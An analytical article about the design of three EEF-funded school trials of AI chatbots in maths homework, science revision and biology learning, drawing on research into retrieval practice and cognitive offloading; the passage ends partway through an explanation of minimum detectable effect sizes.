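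Teams first submitted an outline of up to 2,000 words, and shortlisted teams then wrote a proposal of up to 7,000. The EEF planned to score each proposal from 0 to 4 on four criteria. The team's experience counted for 35% of the result, the method for 40%, research governance (such as ethics and data protection) for 10% and value for money for 15%.

The team's experience therefore mattered almost as much as the quality of the study. If one proposal scored 4 for its team and 2 for its method, and another scored 2 and 4 but was otherwise equal, the better-designed study would win by only 0.1 points out of 4. This favours established organisations, which are more likely to complete a difficult trial in schools but may be less likely to propose an unusual one. The effect on disadvantaged pupils was one of the EEF's main interests but not a separate criterion.

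| Date in 2026 | Step in the EEF's timetable |
|---|---|
| 8 June | Call opens |
| 18 June | Deadline for questions |
| 23 June | EEF publishes its answers |
| 30 June | Deadline for outlines |
| 16 July | EEF invites shortlisted teams to write full proposals |
| 2 September | Deadline for full proposals |
| 16 September | EEF tells the successful teams |
| 20 September to 2 October | Set-up meetings |
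| November | Grants committee decides, and projects begin |

The EEF announced the trials on 27 November, less than six months after it opened the call. Speed is valuable when chatbots change so often, but shortlisted teams had to write their proposals mostly during the school summer holidays, when it is hard to ask teachers whether a plan would work in their classrooms.

### From the call to the three trials

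| | June call | November announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Ages 13 to 15 | Years 9 and 10 |
| AI tools | General chatbots, including their study modes | Gemini and Copilot, including guided modes; no product named for biology |
| Design | Experiments in schools or laboratories, possibly in several stages | Three randomised trials with schools |
| Uses of AI | A wide range, including explanation, feedback and planning | Maths homework, science revision and learning biology |
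| Main outcomes | Knowledge, understanding, problem-solving or working memory | Maths knowledge, science revision, and biology learning and retention |
| Follow-up | Medium to long term | Up to about three weeks |

The three trials match most of what the Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) asked for, including its particular interest in disadvantaged pupils. In its June press release, the EEF said it would fund several kinds of study, not only randomised trials, but all three projects it announced are randomised trials. Such trials are well suited to testing whether AI causes pupils to learn more or less, but a small laboratory study might have shown more about how pupils think while they use a chatbot.

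The largest reduction seems to be in follow-up. The longest gap before a test in the EEF announcement is about three weeks, in biology, and the announcement mentions no later test in maths. Three weeks is long enough to detect some forgetting, and longer than in many earlier experiments, but too short to show the effects of a year of regular AI use. Each team must publish a peer-reviewed study plan, which could add later tests or measures such as motivation.

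The EEF mentions surveys in its announcement but does not say whether they will cover earlier AI use. They probably will, since the call required it. The EEF also does not give the cost of the three trials. If they shared the full £2.5 million equally, each would receive about £830,000, nearly twice the EEF's grant of £433,589 for the Aila trial. But the EEF may have kept some of the money for later studies.

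None of the three trials is about writing, although the June press release gave essay planning as an example of what researchers might study, and several of the experiments the EEF cited in its call involved essays. Maths and science answers are usually easier to mark consistently, which may partly explain the choice of subjects. In English and history, a pupil can ask a chatbot to plan and draft a whole essay, and the trials will provide little evidence of how that affects learning.

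## The two trials of guided AI, in maths homework and science revision

The Sierra Leone trial did not show whether Guided Learning also helps with homework, when no teacher leads the session, or how much of any benefit comes from the guidance. Verian's maths trial will test a guided chatbot for homework, and the Behavioural Insights Team's science trial will compare guided and ordinary chatbots.

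Neither team appears to have published a study plan or an information sheet for schools by early December 2026. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) announcement gives the maximum number of schools each trial is seeking, but not the number of pupils, the names of the tests, or whether the researchers will randomise schools, classes or individual pupils. More detail should follow, as the EEF has already published the eligible subjects, the dates of the teachers' weekly diaries and the vouchers for completing them (up to £75) for the Behavioural Insights Team's Copilot trial in colleges.

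Assigning whole schools carries different risks from assigning individual pupils. If Verian assigns whole schools, no teacher has to stop half a class from using Gemini, but the schools with Gemini may happen to have better maths departments. If the Behavioural Insights Team assigns individual pupils, those doing all three kinds of revision can have the same teacher, but a pupil revising without AI may be sitting beside someone using Copilot. In the Maths-Whizz trial, Aston and colleagues had each school use the software in only some year groups. Neither of these trials could do that, because each involves only one year group.

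The EEF's call for research also mentioned cross-over trials, in which the same pupils try each treatment in turn. Pupils could revise electricity with guided AI one month and acids without AI the next, and researchers could compare each pupil's two scores. But a pupil who had learned from the chatbot to ask themselves questions might keep doing so in the session without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it was.

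### Maths homework with Guided Learning

For six weeks, one group of Year 9 pupils will use Gemini's Guided Learning for maths homework, and the other group will have their usual support. Both groups will then take a maths test in class.

Homework marks would be a poor measure of learning, because Gemini may have led a pupil through every step. The EEF describes the science test as unaided but does not say the same of the maths test. Still, teachers can keep chatbots out of a test in class much more easily than out of homework.

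The announcement does not explain how pupils will use Gemini. They might open it only when they are stuck, or work through every question with it. This difference could decide the result, because most pupils in the Tennessee trial rarely chose to ask Khanmigo for help. The AI tutor in Eedi's second trial starts automatically when a pupil gets a question wrong, but Gemini responds only after the pupil types something.

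The EEF also does not say what will happen to pupils who have no suitable device at home. If they have to stay behind at school to use Gemini, they may get a quiet room and a member of staff as well as a chatbot. If they go without Gemini, the trial will provide little evidence about the pupils the EEF is most interested in.

### What usual homework support is

Many English secondary schools set maths homework on an online platform such as Sparx Maths or MathsWatch. Sparx gives each pupil questions to suit their level, offers a short video when they are stuck, marks the answers and reports the results to the teacher. It also sometimes requires pupils to enter an answer they should have written down earlier, which makes guessing and copying harder.

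Such platforms seem to be very common. Eedi's *How to raise attainment in mathematics* describes a trial in 20 UK schools in 2023–24 that compared Eedi with schools' usual maths homework. For this homework, 89% of the comparison group used a platform such as Sparx or MathsWatch. In its own summary of the trial, Eedi instead says that 89% of the comparison teachers used these platforms in their maths classrooms. The schools had agreed to try a new maths platform, so they may have been keener on technology than most.

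Pupils do not always do the homework set on a platform. The article's author, who advises schools on maths teaching, often visits schools where fewer than 20% of pupils complete their online homework.

In November 2026 the EEF finished a small study of whether it could run a trial of school homework clubs. The EEF's *Do homework clubs in secondary schools support maths attainment?* reports that 177 of the 187 schools that answered a survey had a club of some kind. The median school offered four hours a week, about the amount of homework that schools typically set pupils in Years 7 to 9. Staff helped with the work in some clubs and only supervised in others. Nearly all the clubs met after school, when some pupils had other commitments.

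The EEF decided not to go ahead with a trial of homework clubs because it would have been hard to find enough schools without one. Verian does not have this problem, since few schools routinely use Guided Learning for homework. But because homework clubs are so common, nearly every school in the maths trial will probably already offer some help, even if many pupils never use it.

Parents also help, and the amount of help they give varies more than anything a school offers. Some pupils can ask a parent who uses algebra at work, while others have parents who work late shifts, or who learned a different method and worry about confusing them. The EEF notes that disadvantaged pupils can find it harder to complete homework, partly because they lack support and a suitable place to study.

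Usual support also now includes chatbots. The Nuffield Foundation's *Experimentation to evidence*, which introduces a project on how schools can evaluate AI, reports that 80% of 13- to 18-year-olds use AI tools in education. That is higher than the National Literacy Trust's figure, but on either figure many pupils in Verian's comparison group will have used AI for schoolwork before. The EEF has not said whether they must avoid it during the trial, and its two trials with teachers had opposite rules on this.

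### Why the result depends on usual support

The trial will measure the difference between Guided Learning and whatever the other pupils have. Suppose that pupils with Guided Learning average 31 out of 50 on the test. These invented figures show how the same score could look against different kinds of usual support:

| What comparison pupils use for homework | Their average score | Apparent effect of Guided Learning |
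|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, mostly to copy answers | 26 | +5 marks |
| A worksheet, with nobody to ask | 28 | +3 marks |
| A platform with videos and instant marking | 30 | +1 mark |
| A homework club with a maths teacher | 32 | −1 mark |

Gemini is equally good in every row. A report that gave only an average effect of, say, 2 marks would be accurate for the mix of pupils in the trial, but it could mislead a headteacher whose school has an excellent homework club.

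Randomisation makes the comparison fair, but the mix of clubs, platforms and helpful parents in the trial may still differ from that in any particular school. Verian could help by recording what the comparison pupils used and reporting results separately for schools with different kinds of support. Those results would be less precise, because each would come from fewer schools.

If pupils carry on with Sparx and turn to Gemini when they are stuck, the trial will show what a guided chatbot adds to the usual support. If they use Gemini instead, they may lose Sparx's instant marking, and their teachers may lose the reports that show which questions the class got wrong.

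WhatWorked Education, an outside organisation, evaluated Eedi's 2023–24 trial, which involved 2,901 pupils aged 11 to 12 (Eedi, 2025). Pupils who did their homework on Eedi finished 0.17 standard deviations (SD) ahead of the comparison group, or about two months of progress by the EEF's table. In another trial, Eedi found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The company thinks teachers made the difference. In the successful trial, they used the homework results in lessons, for example by starting the next day with the question most pupils had got wrong. In the other, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom at all.

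This is the company's own explanation for a disappointing result, and the two trials may have differed in other ways. But it is plausible, because pupils have more reason to work properly when they expect their teacher to go over their homework than when they are talking to a chatbot and no teacher sees the conversation.

Eedi's experience also suggests that a short trial can miss a benefit. In the successful trial, the benefit took a year to appear, and Eedi says that a six-month study would have found no measurable effect. Pupils in Verian's trial will have six weeks. If a typical Year 9 pupil has four hours of homework a week and one of those hours is maths, they will spend about six hours on maths homework in that time. That is half the time that the Sierra Leone classes were meant to spend with Gemini, and unlike those classes, the pupils will not have a teacher leading the session.

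A short trial can still detect an effect if the test focuses on the topics that pupils have just practised. Six weeks of homework on percentages could plausibly change a score on percentages noticeably, though it would hardly change a score on the whole Year 9 course. But similar scores in the two groups will be weak evidence against using Guided Learning for a whole year.

A homework chatbot might narrow the gap between richer and poorer pupils, because a pupil with nobody to ask at home has the most to gain from any source of help. But it might also widen the gap, because pupils who were already good at maths gained most from Guided Learning in Sierra Leone, and poorer pupils in England start with lower scores on average. The two effects could cancel out in the overall result, which is a good reason to report results for disadvantaged pupils separately.

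### Why the maths trial cannot separate guidance from access

Pupils with Guided Learning will differ from the comparison group in at least two ways. They will have an official chatbot for homework, and it will be in guided mode. The trial as announced has no group using Gemini in standard mode, so it cannot show which of these caused any difference in results.

If pupils with Guided Learning scored 3 marks more than the comparison group, the trial would not show whether the guidance itself helped. Suppose pupils with standard Gemini would have scored 4 marks more than the comparison group. In that case the chatbot helped, but the guidance reduced the gain by 1 mark. If they would instead have scored 2 marks fewer, because they copied, the guidance added 5 marks and made a harmful tool useful.

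The comparison group's own use of AI also makes the result harder to interpret. If half of those pupils use ChatGPT for homework, the trial will compare guided AI partly with no AI and partly with standard AI. A good result could then mean that Guided Learning teaches pupils well, or only that it harms their learning less than standard AI does.

This does not matter for some decisions. A maths department choosing between Guided Learning and its current arrangements needs to know which works better overall, more than why. A trial with two groups needs fewer schools than one with three. Giving pupils standard Gemini for six weeks of homework would also be awkward under the government's safety standards, and the Chinese homework study gives some reason to fear that it would harm them.

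The missing group matters more to people who design or regulate chatbots, because they could not tell from a good result in maths whether withholding answers was responsible. They will have to look to the science trial for that.

### Science revision in three groups

The Behavioural Insights Team will compare three ways for Year 10 pupils to revise for GCSE science: with a chatbot in guided mode, with a chatbot in standard mode and without AI. The chatbot will be Copilot or Gemini. Pupils will have a revision session and sit an unaided test one to two weeks later. The EEF does not say how long the session will be or which topics it will cover.

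Pupils might be revising why a chemical reaction speeds up when it gets hotter. A chatbot in standard mode would explain that the particles move faster, so they collide more often and with more energy, while one in guided mode might ask what has to happen before two particles can react. A pupil without AI might read a page of a revision guide or answer an old exam question.

With three groups, researchers can make three comparisons:

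- Guided mode against standard mode shows the effect of the guidance, because pupils in both groups have a chatbot.
- Standard mode against no AI shows the effect of having an ordinary chatbot.
- Guided mode against no AI shows the effect of having a chatbot that guides.

The effect of having a guided chatbot is the sum of the other two effects:

guided − no AI = (guided − standard) + (standard − no AI)

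The maths trial will estimate only something like the left-hand side. The science trial will estimate both parts on the right.

The Behavioural Insights Team is involved in another maths trial that compares two versions of the same help. NFER's *Action Tutoring Effectiveness Trial* describes Year 10 pupils receiving either 15 or 20 weeks of small-group tuition. Comparing these pupils would show how much the extra five weeks added, but not whether the first 15 helped. Researchers would need pupils with no tuition to find that out, just as the science trial needs pupils without AI.

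The comparison between guided and standard mode is fair only if pupils use the same chatbot in both. A difference between the modes should still reflect the guidance if some schools use Copilot and others use Gemini, as long as all pupils within each school use the same one. But if most pupils in guided mode used Gemini and most in standard mode used Copilot, researchers could not separate the effect of the guidance from the effect of the chatbot. The announcement does not explain how the team will choose between the two products.

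A keen pupil can also get something close to guided revision from standard mode by asking for an explanation and then a quiz. Education Scotland's *Artificial intelligence tools in schools*, which describes a pilot of Gemini in Scottish schools, lists step-by-step explanations of maths problems among the chatbot's ordinary uses. The more pupils use standard mode this way, the smaller the difference between the two modes will be.

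Revision also gives pupils less reason to copy than homework does, because they have nothing to hand in. A pupil revising with standard Copilot who wants to finish quickly will probably skim an explanation and may learn a little from it, whereas a pupil with a page of equations for homework can paste in the questions and learn nothing. Guidance may therefore matter less in revision than in homework. The two trials also differ in subject, pupils' age and length of use, so subtracting the effect of guidance in the science trial from the maths result would not give a reliable estimate of standard Gemini's effect.

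The science trial, like the maths one, needs a careful description of what the group without AI does. In the English note-taking study, pupils who took notes remembered more than those who only used a chatbot, so a chatbot may compare poorly with active revision even if it compares well with rereading. Practice questions would be an even tougher comparison than note-taking.

### Why pupils take the test one to two weeks later

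A test at the end of the revision session would favour whichever method left the material freshest in pupils' minds. A pupil who has just read a clear paragraph about colliding particles can repeat most of it five minutes later. Being able to explain it the following week matters more for a GCSE, and the same pupil may not manage that.

The best-known evidence for this comes from research on retrieval practice, which means trying to recall something instead of looking at it again. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Roediger and Karpicke had 120 American undergraduates study two short science passages. The students then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. The researchers tested some students after five minutes, some after two days and some after a week.

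| Time until the test | Share recalled after rereading | Share recalled after retrieval practice |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 81% | 75% |
| Two days | 54% | 68% |
| One week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading looked better after five minutes but was clearly worse after two days, even though the students who reread had seen the whole passage again while the others had seen only their own incomplete notes. In a second experiment, students who only reread a passage were the most confident that they would remember it, but they remembered the least a week later.

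The same thing happens with pupils of about the right age. McDaniel, Agarwal and colleagues (2011), in *Test-Enhanced Learning in a Middle School Science Classroom*, gave American eighth-graders (ages 13 to 14) short multiple-choice quizzes on some parts of their science course and not on others. Pupils did better in later exams on the parts the quizzes covered, and some of the benefit lasted until the end of the year. Quizzes taken as revision shortly before an exam helped most.

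Psychologists usually explain these results by the effort of recall. Trying to recall an idea seems to make it easier to remember next time, and a pupil who can't recall it finds out what they still need to learn. Rereading feels easier because the words are familiar, and people mistake this familiarity for knowledge.

This is the main reason to expect guided mode to do better in the science trial. Guided mode's questions should make pupils recall what they know about particles, while standard mode gives them a good paragraph to read. If so, pupils using standard mode could score higher than the guided group on a test the same day but lower a week later. The Behavioural Insights Team could check this by also testing some pupils straight after the session, though that test would itself be retrieval practice and might raise their later scores.

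Guided mode may not have such an advantage. A hint that contains most of the answer leaves pupils little to recall. Retrieval also works badly when pupils know too little. *The Effect of Testing Versus Restudy on Retention* (2014), Rowland's review of earlier experiments, found almost no benefit when people recalled half the material or less and received no feedback. A chatbot's feedback should help, but only if pupils stay in the conversation long enough to receive it. Stanford's second review also found that some guided tools did no better than direct answers.

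The EEF is looking into the method separately by funding training for science teachers in retrieval practice, to help pupils connect scientific concepts, according to its *Six new research projects to test approaches in schools*. If that programme works and the guided chatbots do not, the problem is more likely to be the chatbots, or how pupils use them, than the idea of questioning pupils.

The gap between the session and the test should be the same for all three groups. Students who reread in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment recalled 54% after two days but 42% after a week, so a few days can matter as much as the method. If guided classes took the science test after seven days and standard classes after fourteen, guided mode would look more effective than it is. Pupils may also revise again before the test, with or without a chatbot, and the researchers could survey them about this.

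### Three possible results in science

Suppose the science test has 40 marks and the differences between the groups are too large to be chance. These are three invented sets of results:

| | Guided | Standard | No AI | Effect of guidance | Effect of standard AI | Guided AI against no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only guided AI helps | 25 | 20 | 22 | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Both kinds of AI help | 25 | 25 | 22 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
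| Revision without AI works best | 22 | 19 | 25 | +3 | −6 | −3 |

If only guided AI helps, a science teacher should have pupils revise in guided mode and check that they have not switched it off. The teacher might also tell pupils that an ordinary chatbot could leave them worse off than the revision they would otherwise do. This result would most strongly support the government's rule on withholding answers.

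If both kinds of AI help equally, a teacher could encourage pupils to revise with a chatbot and let them choose the mode, rather than spend lesson time making sure they use the guided one. Equal benefits in revision would not show that standard mode is harmless for homework, where pupils have more reason to copy.

In both cases, guided AI beats no AI by 3 marks. A trial with only those two groups, like the one in maths, would produce the same result for both, although a teacher should act differently in each case.

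If revision without AI works best, teachers should keep chatbots out of revision sessions and carry on with whatever the comparison pupils were doing. Even then, a technology company could truthfully advertise that guided mode beat standard mode by 3 marks, and a school that saw only the advertisement might replace its usual revision with something worse. Readers of a claim that a guided chatbot "improved learning" therefore need to know whether the other pupils had an ordinary chatbot or none.

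Averages can also hide opposite effects on different pupils. In the case where both kinds of AI help, the half of pupils with the higher earlier science marks might score 31 with guided AI, 28 with standard AI and 26 without AI, while the other half scored 19, 22 and 18. The averages would still be 25, 25 and 22, but the stronger pupils would learn most from guided AI, which questions them, and the weaker pupils from standard AI, which explains the topic.

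## The biology trial and pupils' judgement about when to use AI

The third trial, in biology, will look at how well pupils decide what kind of help to get. In the maths and science trials, the researchers will make that decision for each pupil, but outside a trial pupils make it themselves, often several times in one piece of homework.

Researchers from Leeds, University College London (UCL) and the National Centre for Social Research will have some Year 9 pupils learn biology with AI tools and others learn it without them. About three weeks afterwards, they will test what the pupils have learned and still remember. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, they will also study how good pupils are at deciding which tasks to hand over to AI. The team wants to recruit up to 20 schools, far fewer than either of the other trials.

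The Education Endowment Foundation has not named the investigators, the AI tools or the biology topics, or explained how the team will measure pupils' judgement. As of early December 2026, the team did not appear to have published a study plan. Much of the research on how people decide to offload comes from UCL, where the psychologist Sam Gilbert works. The announcement does not mention Gilbert, but the foundation's call for research cited Gilbert's work on offloading, so that work is a reasonable guide to what the trial might measure.

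### When offloading helps and when it harms

In a biology lesson, a chatbot could draw pupils' graphs and leave them more time to explain the results, or it could write the explanation too.

Calculators are the best precedent for the hopeful view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, and a chatbot can make that decision for them. Evan Risko, a psychologist who studies offloading, told TIME (2026) that AI is "starting to creep into the things we thought were cognitively ours".

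There is some evidence that offloading frees mental effort for learning. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) describes research in which generative AI reduced part of students' mental load and left them more room to build understanding. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found storing some information elsewhere can also help people remember new material. In one of the American experiments with ordinary chatbots, undergraduates who spent less time writing and more time reading did better on an unaided test.

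Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is AI making us stupid?* that people acquire skills by practising them, so handing the practice to AI will almost certainly get in the way. They also think existing skills can fade. In one study, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. After its introduction, the same doctors found them in 22.4% of patients when working without the tool. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed. A doctor losing a skill is also in a different position from a pupil who has never had it.

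Another experiment they describe is closer to a biology lesson. People learned about a topic with either Google search or an AI tool, then advised a friend about it without help. Those who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less and gave shorter, less helpful advice.

Cash and colleagues are less worried about basic abilities such as attention and working memory. Years of research on "brain training" suggest that practice hardly improves these abilities in general, so a lack of practice may not damage them much either. If that is right, a pupil who lets Gemini explain photosynthesis may not learn it but will probably still be able to concentrate. The biology trial tests what pupils have learned, where harm is more likely to appear. It is still unknown whether years of offloading in childhood could affect basic abilities, and a test after three weeks cannot settle that.

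AI's effect on learning probably depends on whether it takes over the work that the task was meant to teach, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lodge and Loble (2026) make a similar distinction in *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education*. According to the university's summary, *Experts warn unstructured AI use in schools risks cognitive atrophy* (2026), they want students to offload "lower-order tasks" while learning to regulate their own studying.

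This is sensible advice for a teacher planning a lesson, but it is hard for a pupil to follow, because a pupil who does not yet know the subject has to guess which parts matter. For example, naming the parts of a cell may be the whole point of a 13-year-old's homework, even though it is a lower-order task for a biologist.

### Why people offload

The theory behind much of this research comes from Risko and Gilbert's *Cognitive Offloading* (2016). They argue that whether people offload a task depends partly on how demanding it would be without help and partly on how able they think they are to do it. This second factor is a metacognitive judgement, which can be wrong. According to Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, one of the paper's main points is that people who misjudge their abilities may offload at the wrong times.

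Pupils who know the same amount of biology can rely on AI too much or too little if they misjudge what they know. For example, two pupils might each be able to get seven out of ten questions on respiration right without help. One expects to get only four right, so asks Copilot about every question. The other expects to get all ten right, asks about none and hands in three wrong answers.

Experiments with adults support the idea that confidence matters apart from ability. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) reviews one study in which people's opinion of their memory had practically no relation to how good it was (a correlation of −0.01), yet still predicted how often they set reminders. Gilbert explained in the Psychonomic Society's *For a cognitive boost, offload it* that people use a reminder when they expect their memory to fail, and that this expectation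 is not always correct.

People also sometimes set too few reminders. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) links compulsive traits to setting fewer reminders, and attributes part of that link to overconfidence.

### How researchers measure the decision

Gilbert's experiments use a simple computer game. Players drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but a few circles have to go to a different side, which players must remember until that number comes up. They can rely on memory or move the circle next to the correct side in advance, much as someone might leave a library book by the front door as a reminder.

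Players used reminders fairly sensibly. They set more of them when they had three circles to remember instead of one, and when the game interrupted them with sums, which were also the conditions where their unaided memory was worse. The game has some connection with ordinary life, since people who did well at it were slightly more likely to remember to visit a web page for a small bonus over the following week.

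To find out whether people set too many reminders, the researchers put a price on them. In the later version of the game, a player earns 10 points for each special circle remembered unaided, or a smaller number, from 1 to 9, for each one remembered with reminders. The computer first makes everyone play some rounds each way to measure their accuracy. The offer at which the two methods would earn the same is then:

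best switching point = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* (Engeler and Gilbert, 2020), 116 American adults played this game online. The 58 in the comparison group got 50.2% of the special circles right from memory and 96.3% with reminders. For a player with those averages, the best switching point is 10 × 0.502 ÷ 0.963, or about 5.2 points. That player should rely on memory when the offer is 5 points or less and use reminders when it is 6 or more.

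The group in fact switched at about 4.1 points. The gap of roughly 1.2 points is the "reminder bias", and a positive number means too many reminders. Each round had ten special circles, so the choices looked like this:

| Points offered per circle with reminders | Expected score with reminders | Expected score from memory | Best choice | Typical choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 50 | Memory | Memory |
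| 4 | 39 | 50 | Memory | Either |
| 5 | 48 | 50 | Memory | Reminders |
| 6 | 58 | 50 | Reminders | Reminders |

At an offer of 5 points, the typical player gave up about 2 points out of 50 for a much easier round, which is reasonable unless only points matter. Using reminders was a worse choice at an offer of 4, because it meant giving up about 12 points. People differed a great deal, and the spread of scores suggests that some set too few reminders.

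The Leeds team could adapt this method to biology. Pupils would answer some questions alone and some with a chatbot, and then choose whether to use the chatbot, with fewer marks for a correct answer that used it. If a correct answer without AI earned 10 marks, a pupil who got 60% right alone and 90% right with AI should use AI only when a correct answer with it earned more than about 6.7 marks (10 × 0.6 ÷ 0.9). A pupil who used AI even for 4 marks would be relying on it too much.

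This would show whether pupils know when AI will help them get an answer right, but not whether they know when it will stop them learning, which is the judgement schools care about. The three-week test could help if the researchers checked whether pupils later did worse on the topics they had chosen to offload. But pupils would probably choose the topics they found hardest, and would have done worse on those anyway. To address this, the researchers could ask pupils which topics they would like help with, and then decide at random who gets it.

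### Whether feedback improves people's choices

If poor self-knowledge causes poor offloading, better self-knowledge should correct it. Engeler and Gilbert tested this with the other 58 players, who predicted their score before each practice round. Afterwards the computer told them whether they had been too confident, not confident enough or about right.

The feedback made players' confidence in their unaided memory more accurate. Players without it underestimated their memory by about 15 percentage points, while those with it were out by less than 1 point on average. But players who received feedback still used too many reminders. Their average bias towards reminders was 1.64 points, compared with 1.16 in the other group, although the experiment was not designed to test whether feedback increased this bias.

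Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people may want to avoid mental effort, and perhaps also the embarrassment of making mistakes. Everyone earned $7.50 however well they played, so they had little reason to try harder. In a related study, paying people by their score reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In an earlier experiment, the bias disappeared when players were told which method was likely to earn more points. A computer can work out the better method for a game with circles, but a teacher cannot easily do so for 30 pupils and a page of biology questions.

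Maier and colleagues tried a different kind of feedback in August 2026, with 704 adults in the UK. The participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Most had an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only if asked. After each problem, some saw a short message about how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice about their understanding next time. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help, and some had both the messages and this scoring system.

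| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Average score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 65% |
| AI assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback messages | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for using less help | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The messages seem to have helped. People who saw them asked for fewer full answers and scored about 66% on the test, compared with 60% for other AI users. They were also less likely to get into the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, they asked for the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with about 70% for people without the messages. The points made no significant difference to how often people asked for full answers or to their test scores.

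These results are promising but uncertain. The effects of the messages passed the researchers' pre-specified tests, but the 95% confidence intervals either include no effect or only just exclude it. And the messages only brought AI users level with people who had no AI.

This result is odd compared with that of the reminder experiment, where Engeler and Gilbert's feedback made people better judges of their own ability but did not improve their choices. The messages in the fractions experiment improved people's choices, but Maier and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well people predicted their scores or knew which of their answers were right. One possible reason is that the messages were about the downside of asking for an answer, whereas the feedback in the reminder experiment was about the accuracy of a prediction. People may not need to know exactly how good they are at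 fractions to see that reading a solution was not practice.

In the biology trial, then, pupils' judgement may be only loosely connected to their behaviour. If the team measures judgement with a questionnaire, or by asking them to predict their scores, it should also record what pupils ask the AI to do.

Confidence in the chatbot may matter as well as self-confidence, but the evidence conflicts. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a survey of 319 office workers and other professionals in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. In the fractions experiment, people asked for significantly more full answers if they doubted their own ability or enjoyed hard thinking less, but not if they trusted AI more.

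### What is known about children and teenagers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults. Gilbert and colleagues conclude from their review that children's use of reminders changes as they grow up, partly because their judgement of their own thinking changes, so 13-year-olds may not decide as adults do. Remembering where to put a circle is also very different from learning biology.

There is much less research on children's offloading to AI, and POST found little. Cash and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the effects of offloading depend on age, and whether people can learn to offload strategically. Both questions bear directly on the trial. One study found that the link between using AI and weaker critical thinking was strongest among its youngest participants, but this was a correlation, and young people who find critical thinking hard may use AI more.

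The classroom experiments provide some indirect, discouraging evidence about teenagers' judgement. Both the English pupils in the note-taking study and the Turkish pupils with AI thought the chatbot had helped them more than it had. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* makes the general point that people may not notice how offloading harms them.

The adults in the reminder game underestimated what they could do alone, while these pupils overestimated what they had gained from the AI. Both mistakes lead to too much offloading, but they need different remedies. Telling anxious pupils that they know more than they think could persuade them to try a question before opening Gemini. It would not help a pupil who has just read a clear paragraph about the heart and wrongly believes they could now write it themselves, but a short test without the chatbot might.

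Year 9 pupils may also vary more than an average would show. In the fractions experiment, a few people repeatedly asked for full answers, while most people with the assistant never asked for one. If pupils in the biology trial behave similarly, the team could learn more from describing those who hand nearly all their work to the AI than from an average score for judgement.

### Why good judgement may not carry over to homework

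Pupils who judge well when to use AI in biology will not necessarily do so in other subjects. *Intention offloading* (2024) found that adults' use of reminders depended on their general confidence and their confidence in the particular task. A pupil who sensibly tries biology questions alone may still ask ChatGPT to answer every French question if they feel hopeless at French.

Homework is a harder case because the pupil's goal may change. In the reminder game, players aim to score points, can see on the screen what they give up by using help, and get the result at once. In the fractions experiment, people knew that they would soon take a test without AI. A pupil with homework due tomorrow may only want to finish it. As Maier and colleagues point out, giving the work to AI then saves effort, while doing it without AI brings little immediate reward.

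In an invented example, a pupil has ten homework questions about the heart. Without AI, they would take 40 minutes, get six right and score 7 out of 10 on a class test three weeks later. With ChatGPT, they would take five minutes, get all ten right and score 4 on the test. The pupil might predict all these numbers correctly and still use ChatGPT, because they want a good homework mark and a free evening. Training in self-knowledge would not change that decision, because the pupil's judgement is already excellent and they are using it to get the homework done.

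*Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* (2022) describes the best use of a tool as relying on it as often as necessary but as seldom as possible. What is "necessary" for this pupil depends on whether the aim is to get ten correct answers or to understand the heart. The opinion article *Pupils using AI to do coursework are cheating themselves* (Whittaker, 2026) argues that schools must warn pupils that getting a short-term grade this way may leave them with a longer-term gap. A warning may help pupils who have not noticed this risk, but some know about it and accept it.

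Teachers could try to change the incentives instead, for example by giving more marks for work done without AI. But this might discourage pupils from asking for useful explanations as well as answers. The points system in the fractions experiment reduced people's use of the assistant in general, not just their requests for full answers, and their test scores did not improve. At home, pupils could also use AI and say they hadn't, which a teacher would find hard to check.

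Even a careful classroom measure may therefore overstate how well pupils judge when to use AI for homework. The Leeds team could test this by giving the same pupils two similar biology tasks, one they know will be followed by a test and one they only have to hand in. If the pupils who chose well on the first task had AI do all of the second, schools would need to give them a better reason to do their homework themselves, and lessons in judging their own ability would be of little use.

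## What the three trials can and cannot show

Each of the three teams will report an average difference between its groups, with a range of uncertainty. The EEF has not announced whether the researchers will assign whole schools or individual pupils to the treatments, and that choice will heavily affect the width of the range.

### The smallest effect a trial can detect

Researchers plan a trial around its minimum detectable effect size (MDES), the smallest true effect it can reliably find. As Dong and Maynard explain in *PowerUp!* (2013), "reliably" usually means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, with a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none. For a trial that assigns whole schools to one of two groups, the formula is:

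MDES = M × √[ρ(1 − R²) ÷ (P(1 − P)J) + (1 − ρ)(1 − R²) ÷ (P(1 − P)Jn)]

- M is a multiplier that combines the 80% and the 5%. It is about 2.86 for a trial with 51 schools.
- ρ (rho) is the share of the variance in scores that lies between schools rather than between pupils in the same school. Variance is the standard deviation squared.
- R² is the share of that variance which pupils' earlier scores explain. For simplicity, it is the same here for schools and for pupils.
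- P is the share of schools that receive the treatment.
- J is the number of schools.
- n is the number of pupils tested in each school.

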